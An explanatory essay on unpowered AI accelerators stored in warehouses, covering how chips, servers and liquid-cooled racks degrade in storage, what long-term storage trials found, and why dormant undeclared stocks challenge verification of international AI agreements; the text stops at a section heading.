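# Switched-off AI chips in warehouses: how well they keep, and why they are hard to detect

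## What a dormant stock is, and the argument about detecting it

Companies train and run modern artificial intelligence (AI) systems on accelerators, processors built to multiply and add thousands of numbers at once. The best known is the H100 from the American company NVIDIA; Google, Amazon, AMD and Huawei design others. Most accelerators run by the thousand in data centres, large buildings with high-capacity power lines and cooling equipment.

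Researchers who design possible international agreements on AI pay close attention to these chips. AI systems also depend on data and algorithms, but anyone can copy those onto a drive, whereas chips are physical objects. *Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager and colleagues, 2025) gives this as the reason why controls on chips are easier to verify than controls on data or algorithms. However, many of the usual ways of finding chips from a distance rely on the large amounts of electricity they use and heat they give off when running. A switched-off chip uses no electricity and gives off no heat, and its owner can store it in its packaging in an ordinary warehouse.

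A dormant stock is a set of AI accelerators that someone owns but has neither installed nor powered. Could outsiders learn that one exists? If they mostly could not, where should the people who check an agreement put their effort?

### What is in the boxes

The smallest thing an owner can store is the bare accelerator. NVIDIA sells the H100 as a module called SXM, which draws up to 700 watts and fits onto a board inside a specialised server, and as a card that draws 300 to 350 watts and fits more ordinary air-cooled servers. Neither works without a server. A crate of bare modules packs the most computing power into the least space, but its owner still has to get servers before using them.

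The next size up is the eight-chip server. NVIDIA's DGX H100 holds eight H100s along with two conventional processors, memory, drives, network cards and six power supplies. It is 36 centimetres high, 48 wide and 90 deep, weighs 130 kilograms and draws up to 10.2 kilowatts. A newer eight-chip server, the DGX B300, gives a fair idea of the size and weight when packaged. NVIDIA ships it in a package of about 1.07 by 0.71 by 1.18 metres, or a little under a cubic metre, which weighs between 163 and 208 kilograms depending on how the server is powered.

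Chips can also be stored as full racks, cabinets that each work as one machine. NVIDIA's *Hardware* guide to the DGX GB200 lists 18 compute trays with four accelerators and two conventional processors each (72 accelerators in all), nine trays of switches that connect the accelerators, power shelves, and manifolds for liquid cooling. TechRadar's *This is what Nvidia's exaflop supercomputer in a rack looks like* gives the weight as 1.36 tonnes and the power draw as 120 kilowatts. NVIDIA's later GB300 version has the same number of accelerators and is fully liquid-cooled. A stored rack needs less assembly than a crate of modules, but it can't be used without a building that has liquid cooling and a very large power supply, and it has more parts that could deteriorate in storage.

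### Counting unlike chips

Because accelerators differ so much in speed, analysts convert counts of them into H100-equivalents, the number of H100s that would supply the same computing power. *AI Chip Sales*, a database from the research organisation Epoch AI, divides a chip's peak number of 8-bit operations per second by the H100's, then multiplies the result by the number of chips. By this measure, a million of Google's TPUv7 chips make about 2.3 million H100-equivalents.

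Treaty drafters need a measure of computing power they can write into a legal definition. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), a draft from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, defines one H100-equivalent as 989 trillion 16-bit operations per second. Multiplying that speed, in trillions, by the bit length (989 × 16) gives a score of 15,824, which the draft calls Total Processing Performance. Defining an H100-equivalent by speed or by this score usually gives the same result, because a chip's peak speed tends to double when the numbers it handles are half as long. Both definitions use chip specifications, and Epoch AI warns that real performance can differ from these.

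By January 2026 the world's cumulative stock of AI chips had passed 15 million H100-equivalents, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer*. Nobody can tell from that total how many chips are dormant, because Epoch AI tries to count chips that are delivered and ready to install, whether or not they are online in a data centre yet.

### Four states of a chip

People often say "unused" or "offline" of chips in quite different conditions.

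| State | Power drawn by one H100 | Dormant? |
|---|---|---|
| Running | up to 700 W | No |
| Powered but idle | about 72 W, or about 122 W with a program attached | No |
| Installed but switched off | none, though the server's management controller may keep running | No |
| Boxed in a warehouse | none | Yes |

The idle figures are well supported. *The Model Parking Tax* (2026) found that an H100 with nothing loaded draws 71.8 watts, and *Measurement of Generative AI Workload Power Profiles for Whole-Facility Data Center Infrastructure* (2026) found 72.5 watts on Kestrel, an American supercomputer. The draw jumps to roughly 122 watts when a program opens a session on the chip, even if the program calculates nothing, and the chip's clock rises from 345 to 1,980 megahertz at the same time. The amount of memory a waiting AI model fills makes no detectable difference to the draw. At these rates,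 10,000 idle H100s use between 0.7 and 1.2 megawatts, not counting the fans and the rest of the servers, so an idle cluster uses far more power than one that is switched off.

A server can also be only partly switched off. According to NVIDIA's manual, the DGX H100 will not boot unless at least three of its six power supplies work. With fewer, only the management controller remains available, a small separate computer that technicians use to administer the machine remotely. So a server that cannot compute may still draw some electricity and respond over a network. The building matters more for detection, because chips that are installed but off sit in a facility already fitted with power and cooling for them, and that facility can be found. Scher and colleagues provide for this state. Where no method can show what a chip is being used for, inspectors would continually confirm that it stays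 off, which they can do because they know where it is.

Only the boxed chip counts as dormant here. It doesn't have to be new, because an operator can pull working servers out of a data centre, crate them and send them to storage.

### Why a halt would have to reach into the warehouse

If states agree to cap the number of accelerators each may hold, boxed chips have to count, or a state could get around the cap by leaving chips in their boxes. A halt on training is a harder case. Boxed chips train nothing, so their owner is complying with the letter of the agreement, but could quickly start violating it.

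Arms controllers call such a move breakout: a party that appears to comply turns suddenly to the prohibited activity, using capacity it has held in reserve, and hopes to finish before others can react. In the draft by Scher and colleagues the prohibited end is artificial superintelligence, AI so far beyond human ability that it could plan and carry out humanity's destruction, and the breakout time is the interval between a group's first attempt at building it and its success. If the world had dismantled its chips and the factories behind them, they reckon, a country might need a decade or more to build the infrastructure for such an attempt. A full warehouse removes that wait. What remains is roughly

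breakout time ≈ time to install the chips + C / (N × r)

where C is the number of operations the training run needs, N the number of H100-equivalents, and r the useful speed of each. Scher and colleagues assume 8-bit arithmetic at half the H100's peak speed, which makes r about 10¹⁵ operations per second. The largest training run their draft would permit is 10²⁴ operations. Sixteen H100s would need two years for that, 1,000 would need just under twelve days, and 10,000 would need a little over a day.

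Those last figures make a violation look somewhat easier than it would be. The ceiling of 10²⁴ is deliberately low (the Chinese model DeepSeek-V3 took about three times as much), and a run a hundred times larger would keep the same 10,000 chips busy for nearly four months. The formula also covers only a single training run that uses a known recipe and works the first time, and one such run might not produce superintelligence. Still, the number of chips, N, is in the denominator, so adding a hidden stock would shorten the run.

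A reserve of chips can be used both to train new models and to run existing ones. Scher and colleagues argue that once some existing AI can do a substantial share of AI research by itself, rules have to cover running models as well as training them. The owner of a dormant stock could then switch it on to run AI that does research.

Their draft therefore requires monitoring for any set of chips above 16 H100-equivalents, whether or not the chips are plugged in. Three eight-chip servers in the same building are enough to qualify. Broken and surplus chips also stay in the records until somebody certifies that they have been destroyed.

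Scher and colleagues argue that the danger depends on the absolute number of unmonitored chips, not their share of the world total. Chips in storage today would therefore still matter even if new production soon far exceeds them. This seems right, but it assumes that old chips remain worth using, which is a separate question.

### Declared and undeclared holdings

Harack and colleagues define verification as any process by which the members of an agreement can assess each other's compliance. States can do some of this alone, with satellites and spies. The rest needs the cooperation of the state being examined, and negotiators often give that work to a standing organisation. The usual model is the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which checks that states do not divert nuclear material to weapons. A state reports what it has and where, and IAEA inspectors visit, compare the report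 with what they find, and ask about any discrepancies.

Holdings that a state has reported to the verifying body are declared, and all others are undeclared, whether or not the chips are running. A declared dormant stock is among the easiest cases for an inspector because nothing moves. Inspectors can count the crates, open a sample, read the serial numbers, seal the door and come back in six months. For an undeclared stock, they have no list to check, and if they don't know the warehouse exists, they can't use it to show that the state's report is incomplete.

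Nuclear history suggests how much this matters. Baker (2023), in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, found that the older nuclear safeguards, which focused on declared facilities, repeatedly failed to detect undeclared ones. Every weapons programme they missed was discovered or ended before it produced a weapon, but Iraq came close, which led governments to strengthen the system considerably. The strengthened system had no known major failure when Baker wrote. To find undeclared sites, it relied heavily on tips from national intelligence agencies, followed by visits to the suspected sites.

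The hard case for AI chips is a stock that is both dormant and undeclared, and the argument below is about that case.

### The argument

1. Chips survive storage. An accelerator that its owner boxes today will still work when somebody switches it on years later, so a stock laid down before or during an agreement remains a threat to it. The soft spot is the step from working to mattering, because a chip can power up perfectly and still be too outdated, or too short of usable supporting equipment, to be worth the trouble.

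2. Stored chips have almost no physical signature, meaning no measurable effect such as heat, power draw or a distinctive building that would reveal them from outside. "Almost" carries a good deal of weight here, since people still have to deliver, guard and eventually install the chips, and each of those activities might be noticed.

3. Knowledge of stored chips must therefore come mainly from records: who made each chip, who bought it and who has held it since. Scher and Thiergart (2025), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, describe records of this sort, in which firms document each transfer and period of storage along the supply chain. The "therefore" moves too fast, however, because it passes over informers and intelligence services, the very sources that Baker credits with leads on undeclared nuclear sites.

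4. Records are most reliable at acquisition, the step at which a chip passes from its maker or seller to its first holder. A handful of companies make nearly all advanced accelerators, the seller has its own reasons to keep accurate books, and inspectors can compare those books with an audit at the factory. None of this helps with the opening stock, the millions of chips that people already held before anyone began keeping records for an agreement.

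The conclusion is that a verifying body should concentrate its effort on the moment of acquisition.

Satellites, inspections and informers still have a role under this argument. The claim is only that an extra hour of an inspector's time, or an extra million in the budget, usually provides more assurance at the point of sale than in a search for warehouses. The consequences of being wrong depend on which premise fails. If chips spoil or become worthless within a year or two, the stock is a short-lived problem and the rest of the argument hardly matters. If warehouses are easy to spot, the stock is still dangerous, but inspectors can go and look for it, and records are no longer especially important. A failure of the fourth premise would be the most awkward, because verifiers would depend on records, and the best time to make them would already have passed for the chips that worry them most.

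## What storage does to an accelerator

The argument's first premise depends on shelf life, which is how long an unpowered device can be stored and still work when switched on. Other industries have long had to store chips, because a chip may be sold for only a few years while the aircraft, train or power station that uses it runs for decades. Operators therefore buy a large final batch and store it, and engineers have documented what can go wrong.

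The main reference is IEC 62435, a series of International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) standards on storing semiconductor devices for more than a year. Part 2, IEC's *Electronic components* (2017), covers deterioration, and part 6, IEC's *Electronic components* (2018), covers packaged and finished devices. Part 4, whose Slovak edition is ÚNMS SR's *Electronic components* (2019), covers storage methods. Part 9, whose British edition is BSI's *Electronic components* (2021), extends to assembled boards. *Guidelines for the Long-Term Storage of Components, Subassemblies and Devices* (2014), from the German electrical manufacturers' association ZVEI, covers many of the same topics, with more on batteries and capacitors.

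These documents were not written for AI accelerators, but accelerators are made of the same materials as other electronics: silicon, copper, solder, plastic and a little gold. IEC rates the technical risks of long-term storage as fairly low, as long as the owner firmly controls the storage environment. It also warns that following the standard doesn't guarantee that a part will work after storage.

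### What being switched off spares the chip

A running accelerator wears out in several ways that a boxed one doesn't. One is electromigration, which happens only while current is flowing. The current pushes metal atoms along the chip's very fine wires, and after enough years the atoms leave a gap in one place or pile up into a short circuit in another.

Transistors also age under voltage. Each one has an extremely thin insulating layer, and the electric field across it gradually traps charge in it. This shifts the voltage at which the transistor switches, so the chip slows down or makes errors, and in the worst case the layer breaks down. A chip in storage has no voltage across its transistors, so it doesn't age this way.

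Repeated heating and cooling also strains the solder joints. Silicon, solder and circuit board expand by different amounts, so the joints flex every time a chip warms up for a job and cools down afterwards. A common rule of thumb is that the damage from each cycle grows with roughly the square of the temperature swing. By that rule, a 10-degree swing between day and night in a warehouse would do about one twenty-fifth of the damage of a 50-degree swing in service, and ten years of these daily swings would do less damage than 150 of the larger ones. For comparison, one of the tests that IEC lists for stored parts cycles them between −55 °C and 125 °C 500 to 1,000 times. The swings inside a heavy crate would be smaller than those in the warehouse air, because the contents take hours to warm or cool when the air does.

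Chips age in some ways even without power. The metal wiring is under mechanical tension left over from manufacture, which can slowly pull atoms apart until a void opens. Engineers call this stress voiding, and the IEC lists it among the mechanisms that warm storage speeds up.

### Working out the effect of heat and damp

Most chemical and physical ageing goes faster when it is warmer. Engineers estimate how much faster with the Arrhenius formula:

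acceleration = exp[(Eₐ / k) × (1/T₁ − 1/T₂)]

Here T₁ and T₂ are the cooler and warmer temperatures in kelvin, and k is Boltzmann's constant, 8.617 × 10⁻⁵ electronvolts (eV) per kelvin. Eₐ is the activation energy, the energy barrier atoms must overcome for the process to happen. It varies by process, and 0.7 eV is a common assumption for semiconductors when nobody has measured it.

Suppose one warehouse is at 25 °C (298.15 K) and another at 40 °C (313.15 K). The reciprocals of the two kelvin temperatures differ by 0.0001607. Multiplying that by Eₐ/k, which is 8,123, gives 1.305, and the exponential of 1.305 is about 3.7. A part in the hotter warehouse therefore ages about 3.7 times as fast, so ten years there equal about 37 years in the cooler one.

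The result depends a lot on the activation energy. The factor is about 2.5 with 0.5 eV and about 6.5 with 1.0 eV. Calculating from the average temperature can also understate ageing, because hot months count for more than cool ones. A building that spends three months of the year at 40 °C and nine at 25 °C averages just under 29 °C. At a steady 29 °C or so, parts would age 1.4 times as fast as at 25 °C, but in this building they would age nearly 1.7 times as fast.

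Even the hot warehouse would age a chip more slowly than use does. At 70 °C, a plausible temperature for a busy accelerator, the same formula gives ageing about 36 times as fast as at 25 °C. Ten years of storage at 25 °C would then cause as much of this kind of ageing as three or four months of use. This comparison leaves out the damage that current and voltage cause during use.

The formula is much better for comparing two warehouses than for predicting when a chip will fail. IEC lists a test in which parts sit unpowered at 125 °C or 150 °C for 1,000 or 2,000 hours. With an activation energy of 0.7 eV, 1,000 hours at 125 °C are equivalent to 29 years at 40 °C, but with 0.5 eV they are equivalent to only six. The formula also covers just one process at a time, and a process that hardly shows at 125 °C may be the one that matters at 25 °C. Measured survival after years on a shelf is a better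 guide to when a chip will fail.

The usual correction for humidity is Peck's model, which multiplies the Arrhenius factor by a power of the relative humidity, generally with an exponent near 3. Under this model, cutting the humidity from 80% to 40% at a given temperature makes a part last about eight times as long. Peck fitted the model to tests of plastic-packaged chips kept hot and damp with a voltage applied, and voltage drives some of the worst corrosion by moving metal from one contact towards another. A boxed chip has no voltage on it, so the model probably overestimates the damage from damp storage.

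### Damage that can reach a bare module

Plastic chip packages absorb water from the air, up to about half a percent of their weight according to ZVEI. The water does little harm until someone solders the part to a board. In the soldering oven it flashes into steam, which can crack the package or separate its layers. Engineers call this popcorning. Keeping the part dry in a sealed bag, or baking the water out before soldering, prevents it.

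J-STD-033, a standard from the American industry bodies IPC and JEDEC, sets the handling rules. Once a part is exposed to damp air, it may stay outside its bag only for a limited time. *Long-Term Storage of Electronic Components and Compositions*, an I-Connect007 trade column, cites the standard's definition of safe storage as conditions dry enough to keep the time counted against that limit at zero. The column adds that J-STD-033 doesn't fully cover storage lasting many years, and that most components need very special handling after the first few years.

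That last claim largely doesn't apply to finished accelerators, because an H100 module or card has already been through the soldering oven, as have all the boards in a server. Popcorning becomes a danger again only if a technician later replaces a chip on the board, and baking the board first prevents it. Finished accelerators also largely avoid the problem of oxidised contacts that no longer take solder, which ZVEI considers the main way storage spoils chips and similar components. ZVEI advises storing boards fully assembled where possible. Someone who diverted chips from the supply chain before assembly would still have both problems, and would also need a soldering line.

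Solder causes few problems once a board is complete. The IEC knows of no storage mechanism that compromises packages with properly melted solder balls, provided they are protected from moisture and kept in a warehouse environment. The layers inside a package can still separate if moisture collects between them and the part is then heated and cooled, though a running chip stays far cooler than a soldering oven.

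Corrosion matters more. Water combines with contaminants such as chlorine, fluorine and sulphur compounds, and the mixture corrodes metal or forms conducting branches between contacts. The contaminants come from sea air, exhaust fumes and sometimes the packaging. ZVEI warns that unsuitable plastics release harmful gases. Gold resists this corrosion well, and IEC has found no failure mechanism that storage would cause in chips whose leads have a gold or palladium finish. Connectors need a little more caution because gold plating can have pores that let air reach the metal underneath.

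An SXM module plugs into its server board through many small contacts, many of which carry fast signals at low voltage. ZVEI notes that high voltages and currents burn through dirt on a contact, whereas low electrical loads need a clean surface, so dirt is more likely to disrupt the data contacts than the power contacts. The remedies are simple. Connector caps and clean packaging protect the contacts, and if a module doesn't respond, the friction from unplugging and replugging it scrapes them clean.

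Tin whiskers are harder to prevent. Tin under mechanical stress can grow hair-like crystals, which ZVEI describes as 0.2 to 10 micrometres thick and up to several millimetres long. A whisker that touches a neighbouring contact can cause a short circuit. Lead-free tin solders, which modern electronics use almost everywhere, are especially prone to whiskers. A protective coating over the board slows their growth but doesn't stop it. SAE International's *Long Term Storage of Electronic Devices* leaves whiskers out of its scope because they grow regardless of storage conditions.

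Sources disagree about which temperatures most favour tin whiskers. ZVEI, quoting Wikipedia, says they grow best between room temperature and 80 °C, while I-Connect007 says the risk rises as the temperature falls. This evidence is too weak a basis for choosing a warehouse temperature. Whiskers also grow in running machines, so a boxed accelerator isn't much worse off than one in a data centre. IEC associates them with plain bright tin in parts whose makers took no precautions, so cheap connectors and brackets are probably a greater worry than the accelerator itself.

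Static discharge can destroy a chip instantly by puncturing the insulating layers in its transistors. The risk comes mostly from handling, so a chip in an unopened crate is fairly safe. Bare modules are more exposed than servers, whose metal cases give some shielding. The usual precautions are packaging that lets charge leak away, earthed wrist straps for anyone handling the module, and air that isn't too dry. Old packaging may protect less well, since IEC lists the loss of its antistatic coating among the problems of long storage.

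The last component to consider is the small flash chip that holds the firmware a module needs to start. Flash memory stores data as trapped electric charge, which leaks away over the years, faster in heat. If the firmware becomes corrupted, an otherwise working accelerator may appear dead. The accelerator's large working memory doesn't have this problem, since it loses its data whenever the power goes off anyway. Makers of such flash chips commonly specify around twenty years of data retention. IEC recommends testing programmed parts when they leave storage and keeping the equipment to reprogram them. For an accelerator, this means keeping a copy of the firmware and perhaps a tool that can write it to a board that won't start.

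A bare module has no battery to go flat and no coolant to leak. Its capacitors, which smooth the current supply, are usually ceramic or solid types. Some common kinds of ceramic capacitor lose capacitance over time, but according to ZVEI, heating them above 120 °C reverses the loss, and designers should allow for it. ZVEI knows of no limit on the shelf life of solid tantalum capacitors.

### What a server adds

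According to ZVEI, the shelf life of an assembled board depends on whichever component ages first. BSI warns that different devices inside one module may need different storage conditions. In an eight-chip server, the accelerators are unlikely to be the components that limit shelf life.

Storage is more likely to damage the power supplies. They typically use aluminium electrolytic capacitors, in which a thin layer of oxide separates metal foil from a conducting liquid. During storage the liquid slowly degrades the oxide. When somebody reconnects the power, too much current leaks through until the voltage has rebuilt the layer, which can take several hours. If the leak is bad enough, the capacitor overheats and fails. ZVEI advises against storing these capacitors for more than three years unless the owner tests them and rebuilds the oxide, or the manufacturer advises otherwise.

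Three years is the shortest limit in this guidance for anything likely to be in an ordinary server, but the whole machine can last longer. A technician can restore many old capacitors by raising the voltage slowly while limiting the current. Power supplies slide out of the server, so the owner can replace any that fail, and a DGX H100 still boots with half of its power supplies dead. For very long storage, the owner could leave the power supplies out and buy new ones later, if suitable ones are still on the market.

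Servers also have a coin-sized lithium battery that keeps the clock running and, in many designs, preserves settings while the machine is off. ZVEI puts the life of such cells at 8 to 15 years, and a bit longer in practice, but the circuit around the battery may drain it first. A current of one microamp uses 8.76 milliamp-hours a year, so a 100 milliamp-hour cell would last about eleven years, but only a little over two if the circuit draws five microamps. A flat battery is cheap to replace, but one that leaks onto the main board is a worse problem. An owner can note down the settings and remove the battery before storage.

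The drives that hold a server's operating system and data also use flash memory. They store more data in each cell than a firmware chip does and lose it sooner, particularly after heavy use. Most of what the owner would lose is software that can be reinstalled. Recovering from this is a small job for one server, but could take many days of work for a thousand.

Thermal paste fills the tiny gaps between a chip and its heat sink, the metal block that carries heat away. Over the years, the paste's oils can separate or dry out, which makes the chip run hotter. In working machines, much of the trouble with paste comes from heating and cooling, which squeeze it out of the gap. Storage largely avoids this. A module stored without its heat sink has no paste to dry out. On other modules, a technician can remove the heat sink, clean both surfaces and apply fresh paste. Doing this for eight chips per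 server would be slow across a large stock, so an owner would probably do it only for chips that overheat in testing.

Fans and plastic parts also age, as bearing grease thickens and heat and ultraviolet light make plastic brittle. ZVEI says connectors can shrink until they no longer fit properly. It also says that when pins are pressed into a board without solder and the maker left out a barrier layer, the metal underneath can gradually move into the contact surface, and the joint is then no longer airtight. Such a fault is harder to fix than a dead fan because it shows up as an unreliable connection somewhere in a very complicated machine.

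### Seals and coolant in a rack

A liquid-cooled rack is harder to store once it has held coolant. The coolant runs through hoses and manifolds into metal plates on top of the chips, and some of it stays in low spots and behind valves even after draining. There the additives break down, bacteria may grow, and the metal can corrode. When the pumps start again, loose debris can block one of the very narrow channels inside a plate, causing the chip beneath it to overheat. If the coolant is plain treated water, a hard frost can split a plate.

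Rubber seals are the other weak point. A seal works by pressing back against the surfaces around it, but rubber squashed for years gradually takes on that shape. It may also dry and shrink. The damage doesn't show until the system is under pressure again, when coolant could leak onto electronics worth millions of dollars.

Careful owners would drain the cooling loop, blow it out with dry gas, fill it with nitrogen and cap the ends. When they took the rack out of storage, they would replace the seals they could reach, pressure-test the loop before applying any power, and then flush it. A competent data-centre crew could do all of this, but it takes longer than plugging in an air-cooled server and requires the right seals and couplings, which must have been kept with the racks.

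Racks may also contain rechargeable backup batteries, which age faster than coin cells. ZVEI puts the storage life of lithium-ion batteries at up to six years and suggests recharging them every twelve months to extend it. The owner doesn't need to store these batteries if fresh ones will be available.

### Would an ordinary warehouse do?

The recommended conditions vary, partly because they protect different things.

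| Guidance | Temperature | Relative humidity |
|---|---|---|
| IEC, finished devices | 5 to 40 °C | 10 to 85%, without condensation |
| ZVEI, components in general | 15 to 40 °C, as constant as possible | 30 to 70% |
| ZVEI, batteries | 10 to 25 °C, never above 30 °C | no long periods below 40% or above 95% |
| I-Connect007, components | 12 °C | below 5% |

The ranges from IEC and ZVEI are easy to meet, and IEC even names a warehouse environment as best practice for chips with gold or palladium finishes. I-Connect007's figures are much stricter and look like a poor target for whole machines. Humidity below 5% is lower than the 7% that IEC calls for to control static, and such dry air would harm a server's plastic parts and batteries. Its 12 °C is also slightly below 13.2 °C, the temperature at which pure tin can begin to turn into a crumbly grey form known as tin pest. This is a minor objection,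 because the change is very slow so near the threshold and some alloying metals prevent it. The advice makes most sense for loose components that still have to be soldered.

JEDEC also publishes JEP160, a guide to long-term storage of wafers, bare chips and packaged devices, so it too is more relevant to loose parts than to servers. NVIDIA's storage limits for a particular server take precedence over these general ranges. ZVEI says that only the manufacturer can judge whether a component is suitable for long storage.

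In a temperate climate, a dry building with a sound roof would stay within the IEC range for most of the year, with winter the likely exception. If the air in an unheated warehouse is at 5 °C and 85% relative humidity, it is at the edge of the IEC range and well outside ZVEI's. Heating that air to 15 °C without adding water lowers the humidity to about 43%, which brings the building within both ranges. Many warehouses already have this much heating for their staff.

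Storage is harder in hot, wet places. In a tropical port, the air is salty and the humidity can stay above 80% for long stretches. Sun on a metal roof can push the temperature under it past 40 °C. Heating would make things worse, so the owner needs dehumidifiers, cooling, or some other way to keep damp air away from the hardware.

The simplest way to keep the hardware dry is to seal it in a moisture barrier bag, made of laminated film that lets very little water vapour through. The packer adds a desiccant to absorb the remaining moisture and a card that typically turns from blue to pink if the air inside becomes damp. By Peck's model, lowering the humidity from 80% to 10% would slow corrosion about five hundredfold. Those conditions are too far from the original tests for the figure to be reliable, but it suggests that a good bag almost eliminates corrosion. Packers already use large barrier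 bags to ship machinery by sea, so a server or even a rack would fit in one.

Bags need some attention, because the film tears when people move crates and the desiccant has to be replaced once it is saturated. ZVEI recommends placing the humidity indicator card where it shows through the bag, so staff can check for leaks without opening it. For a mixed machine, it may be wise to remove the batteries and, because of the plastics, to keep the air dry but not as dry as possible. ÚNMS SR also lists more elaborate options, such as cabinets with controlled humidity or oxygen, bags kept under slight pressure with nitrogen, and a second layer of containment. These are practical for a few shelves of bare modules but would be awkward for a hall full of racks.

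A bag doesn't control temperature, so water can still condense on cold hardware when it is unpacked. In air at 25 °C and 60% relative humidity, water condenses on any surface colder than about 17 °C. If workers take a server at 8 °C out of its bag in those conditions, water forms on the boards within minutes, and switching the machine on while it is wet could ruin it. They can avoid this by leaving the crate sealed until its contents have warmed up, which could take a day or more for a heavy rack.

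Cooling the building from 40 °C to 25 °C slows ageing by the factor of 3.7 worked out above, and it also helps the batteries, capacitors and flash memory. This may not be worth the trouble in most climates if the owner expects to use the stock within a couple of years, but it probably would be over ten years in a hot country. Somebody hiding the stock has a reason to avoid cooling, though, because cooling equipment, unlike a sealed bag inside the crate, draws power and might be visible from outside.

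## How long a stored stock stays usable and worth keeping

Even if an owner follows all this advice, an accelerator's useful life (the period for which it is worth switching on) can end before its shelf life does, because newer hardware or software may make a working chip obsolete.

The time limits that companies attach to electronics have little to do with how long a stored chip stays usable or worth keeping. A warranty is a seller's promise to repair or replace a product for a set period, and it mostly reflects how much risk the seller will accept. A date-code limit is a buyer's rule against parts with a printed manufacturing date more than, say, two years old. According to *Component Reliability After Long Term Storage* (Madsen, 2008), a study for the chipmaker Texas Instruments, companies send large numbers of chips for recycling each year because of such rules, with no technical reason.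 The rules probably began with worries about moisture-proof packaging and about tin-plated leads that might not take solder. The US military used to require a new electrical test for parts more than three years old, but it dropped the requirement in 1995 and now forbids date-code limits on its orders.

### What came out of storage

Texas Instruments has tested its own old stock several times. A 2021 follow-up by Smith, Lange and colleagues, *Long Term Storage Evaluation of Semiconductor Devices*, examined 56 batches of chips that had spent 10 to 21 years in warehouses kept below 30 °C and 80% humidity. They soldered five to ten chips from each batch, 483 in all, and none failed. The company then decided to drop its limits on storage time.

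With no failures among 483 chips, the true failure rate could still be as high as about 0.6% (at 95% confidence). This assumes the chips are independent, but chips from one batch share the same factory and the same shelf. Counting the 56 batches instead, up to about 5% of batches could be bad. The bigger limitation is that the test checked whether old chips would take solder, which hardly matters for an accelerator already on its board. Texas Instruments also sells old stock, so it has an interest in the result.

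Storage conditions in Madsen's earlier study were closer to those in an ordinary warehouse, with temperatures up to 40 °C and humidity up to 90%. The study put the shelf life above 15 years. However, the company had packed 19 of the 20 sampled products within the previous ten years, and the only one older than 15 years was a simple three-pin part.

A trial for the US Army is more informative because it tested whether the chips still worked. Engineers soldered 1,200 plastic-packaged logic chips onto small cards, put them in missile containers and sent them, unpowered, to military sites from Alaska to Florida. *Failure Analysis for the Dual Input Quad NAND Gate CD4011* (Sorensen, 2004) reports that eight chips (0.67%) had failed after 4.5 years in storage, or 7.3 years counting transport and testing. Seven of the eight came from a group of 300 that had started out on a ship, so the failure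 rate was 2.3% in that group and about 0.1% among the other 900.

The cause was corrosion of the aluminium pads where wires join the chip. Sorensen concluded that traces of chloride had probably got in when the manufacturers moulded the plastic, and that damp air then made the pads corrode. No chip had failed at the previous test, after about 3.5 years in storage, so a few years without failures don't prove that a stock is safe. Sorensen expected more failures to follow. According to the report, storage is also harsher than use in one way, because regular use warms a chip and drives out moisture that would stay in a boxed one.

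The largest and oldest body of data is in Malik (1978), *Monolithic Bipolar SSI/MSI Digital & Linear Integrated Circuit Analysis*, which drew on about 20 billion device-hours of storage, mostly from American missile programmes. Failure rates at 25 °C ran from 0.875 failures per billion device-hours for the best military chips to 1,178 for ordinary commercial ones with gold wires on aluminium. At those rates, between one chip in 130,000 and one in a hundred would fail in a year.

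Malik also compared failure rates in use and in storage. For digital chips with aluminium wires, the rate in use was 5 to 71 times the rate in storage. For those with gold wires, it was only 0.5 to 7 times, so some of these chips were expected to fail more often in storage than in use. These ratios come from prediction models and deserve some caution. A year later, *Long-term dormant storage of microelectronic components* (1979) reviewed storage tests of two devices and concluded that the data were too poor to show any ageing pattern.

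More recent work is mildly reassuring. Sandia National Laboratories, which looks after the electronics in American nuclear weapons, set up a 30-year ageing study of thousands of transistors and diodes. After eight years the researchers had seen no significant change, according to Mobility Engineering's *Studies Look at Long-Term Aging of Electronics in Nuclear Weapons*, though they had not expected any so early. Ash, Meredith and colleagues (2014) put over 4,800 samples of 39 commercial chips through harsh environmental tests to see whether they suited long dormant storage. Ultrasound scans showed apparent flaws in some, but the reliability tests largely showed them to be sound.

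### From simple chips to stacked memory

The chips in these trials were far simpler than an accelerator. An H100 has 80 billion transistors and stacks of memory chips beside the processor. Thousands of microscopic connections join the memory chips to one another and to the layer below. Losing one connection can disable part of the memory or the whole module, unless the designers included a spare.

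Even a small failure rate per joint matters because a module has so many joints. If a module has 50,000 joints that must all survive, each joint's chance of failure must be below about one in five million to keep losses under 1% of modules. The 483 chips that Smith and colleagues soldered had roughly 9,600 terminals in total, fewer than the number of joints inside one accelerator, so their test can't rule out a failure rate that would be serious for such a module.

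Small features are another worry because atoms can drift across them sooner. *Electronic Materials Aging* (2020), by JASON, a group of scientists who advise the US government, estimates the distance that atoms drift through a solid as √(Dt), where t is the time and D measures how easily the atoms move. The time they need to cross a feature therefore grows with the square of its width. Between 1971 and 2019, the smallest features in Intel's processors shrank a thousandfold, from 10 micrometres to 10 nanometres. If D stayed the same, atoms could cross the smaller feature in a millionth of the time.

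This risk is probably smaller than it sounds, because designers already have to keep atoms in place for years in chips running at 70 °C or more, where most atoms move much faster than they do in a warehouse. JASON itself says smaller parts can be more vulnerable if designers haven't dealt with the problem.

The corrosion that Sorensen found in the aluminium pads under the wires should matter less for an accelerator's main chips, which connect through solder bumps instead of wires. Damp is still a risk, because contamination sealed in at the factory can cause damage years later. The evidence on lead-free solder has improved slightly. In 2014 ZVEI knew of no reliable information on storing lead-free products for long periods. Smith and colleagues have since tested 40 chips with lead-free solder balls, from four batches that were 10 to 12 years old, and all of them passed.

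Whole assemblies have also survived long storage. JASON describes five earlier studies of chips and assemblies stored around the world for up to 28 years. The commercial plastic-packaged chips survived in all conditions, but some of the boards had deteriorated. This fits the earlier point that an accelerator will probably outlast the equipment around it.

JASON is much more doubtful about 40 to 60 years of storage without monitoring, which it calls difficult and perhaps unrealistic. But it was considering nuclear weapons, which have to work the first time, whereas someone with 10,000 accelerators can test them all and throw away the bad ones.

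If storage destroyed 1% of the accelerators each year, about Malik's worst rate, 9,040 of the 10,000 would still work after ten years. A training run that needed all 10,000 would take about 11% longer on the remaining chips. But if the losses fell at random, only about 45% of the eight-chip servers would still have all eight working chips. Technicians could move good modules from some incomplete servers into others, which would give them 1,130 full servers out of the original 1,250.

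A laboratory could settle much of this by boxing a few hundred accelerators, opening some every year and running them hard for a month. The trial would cost very little compared with the value of the stocks in question, and inspectors could begin with broken-up batches of older models.

### Compared with years of hard use

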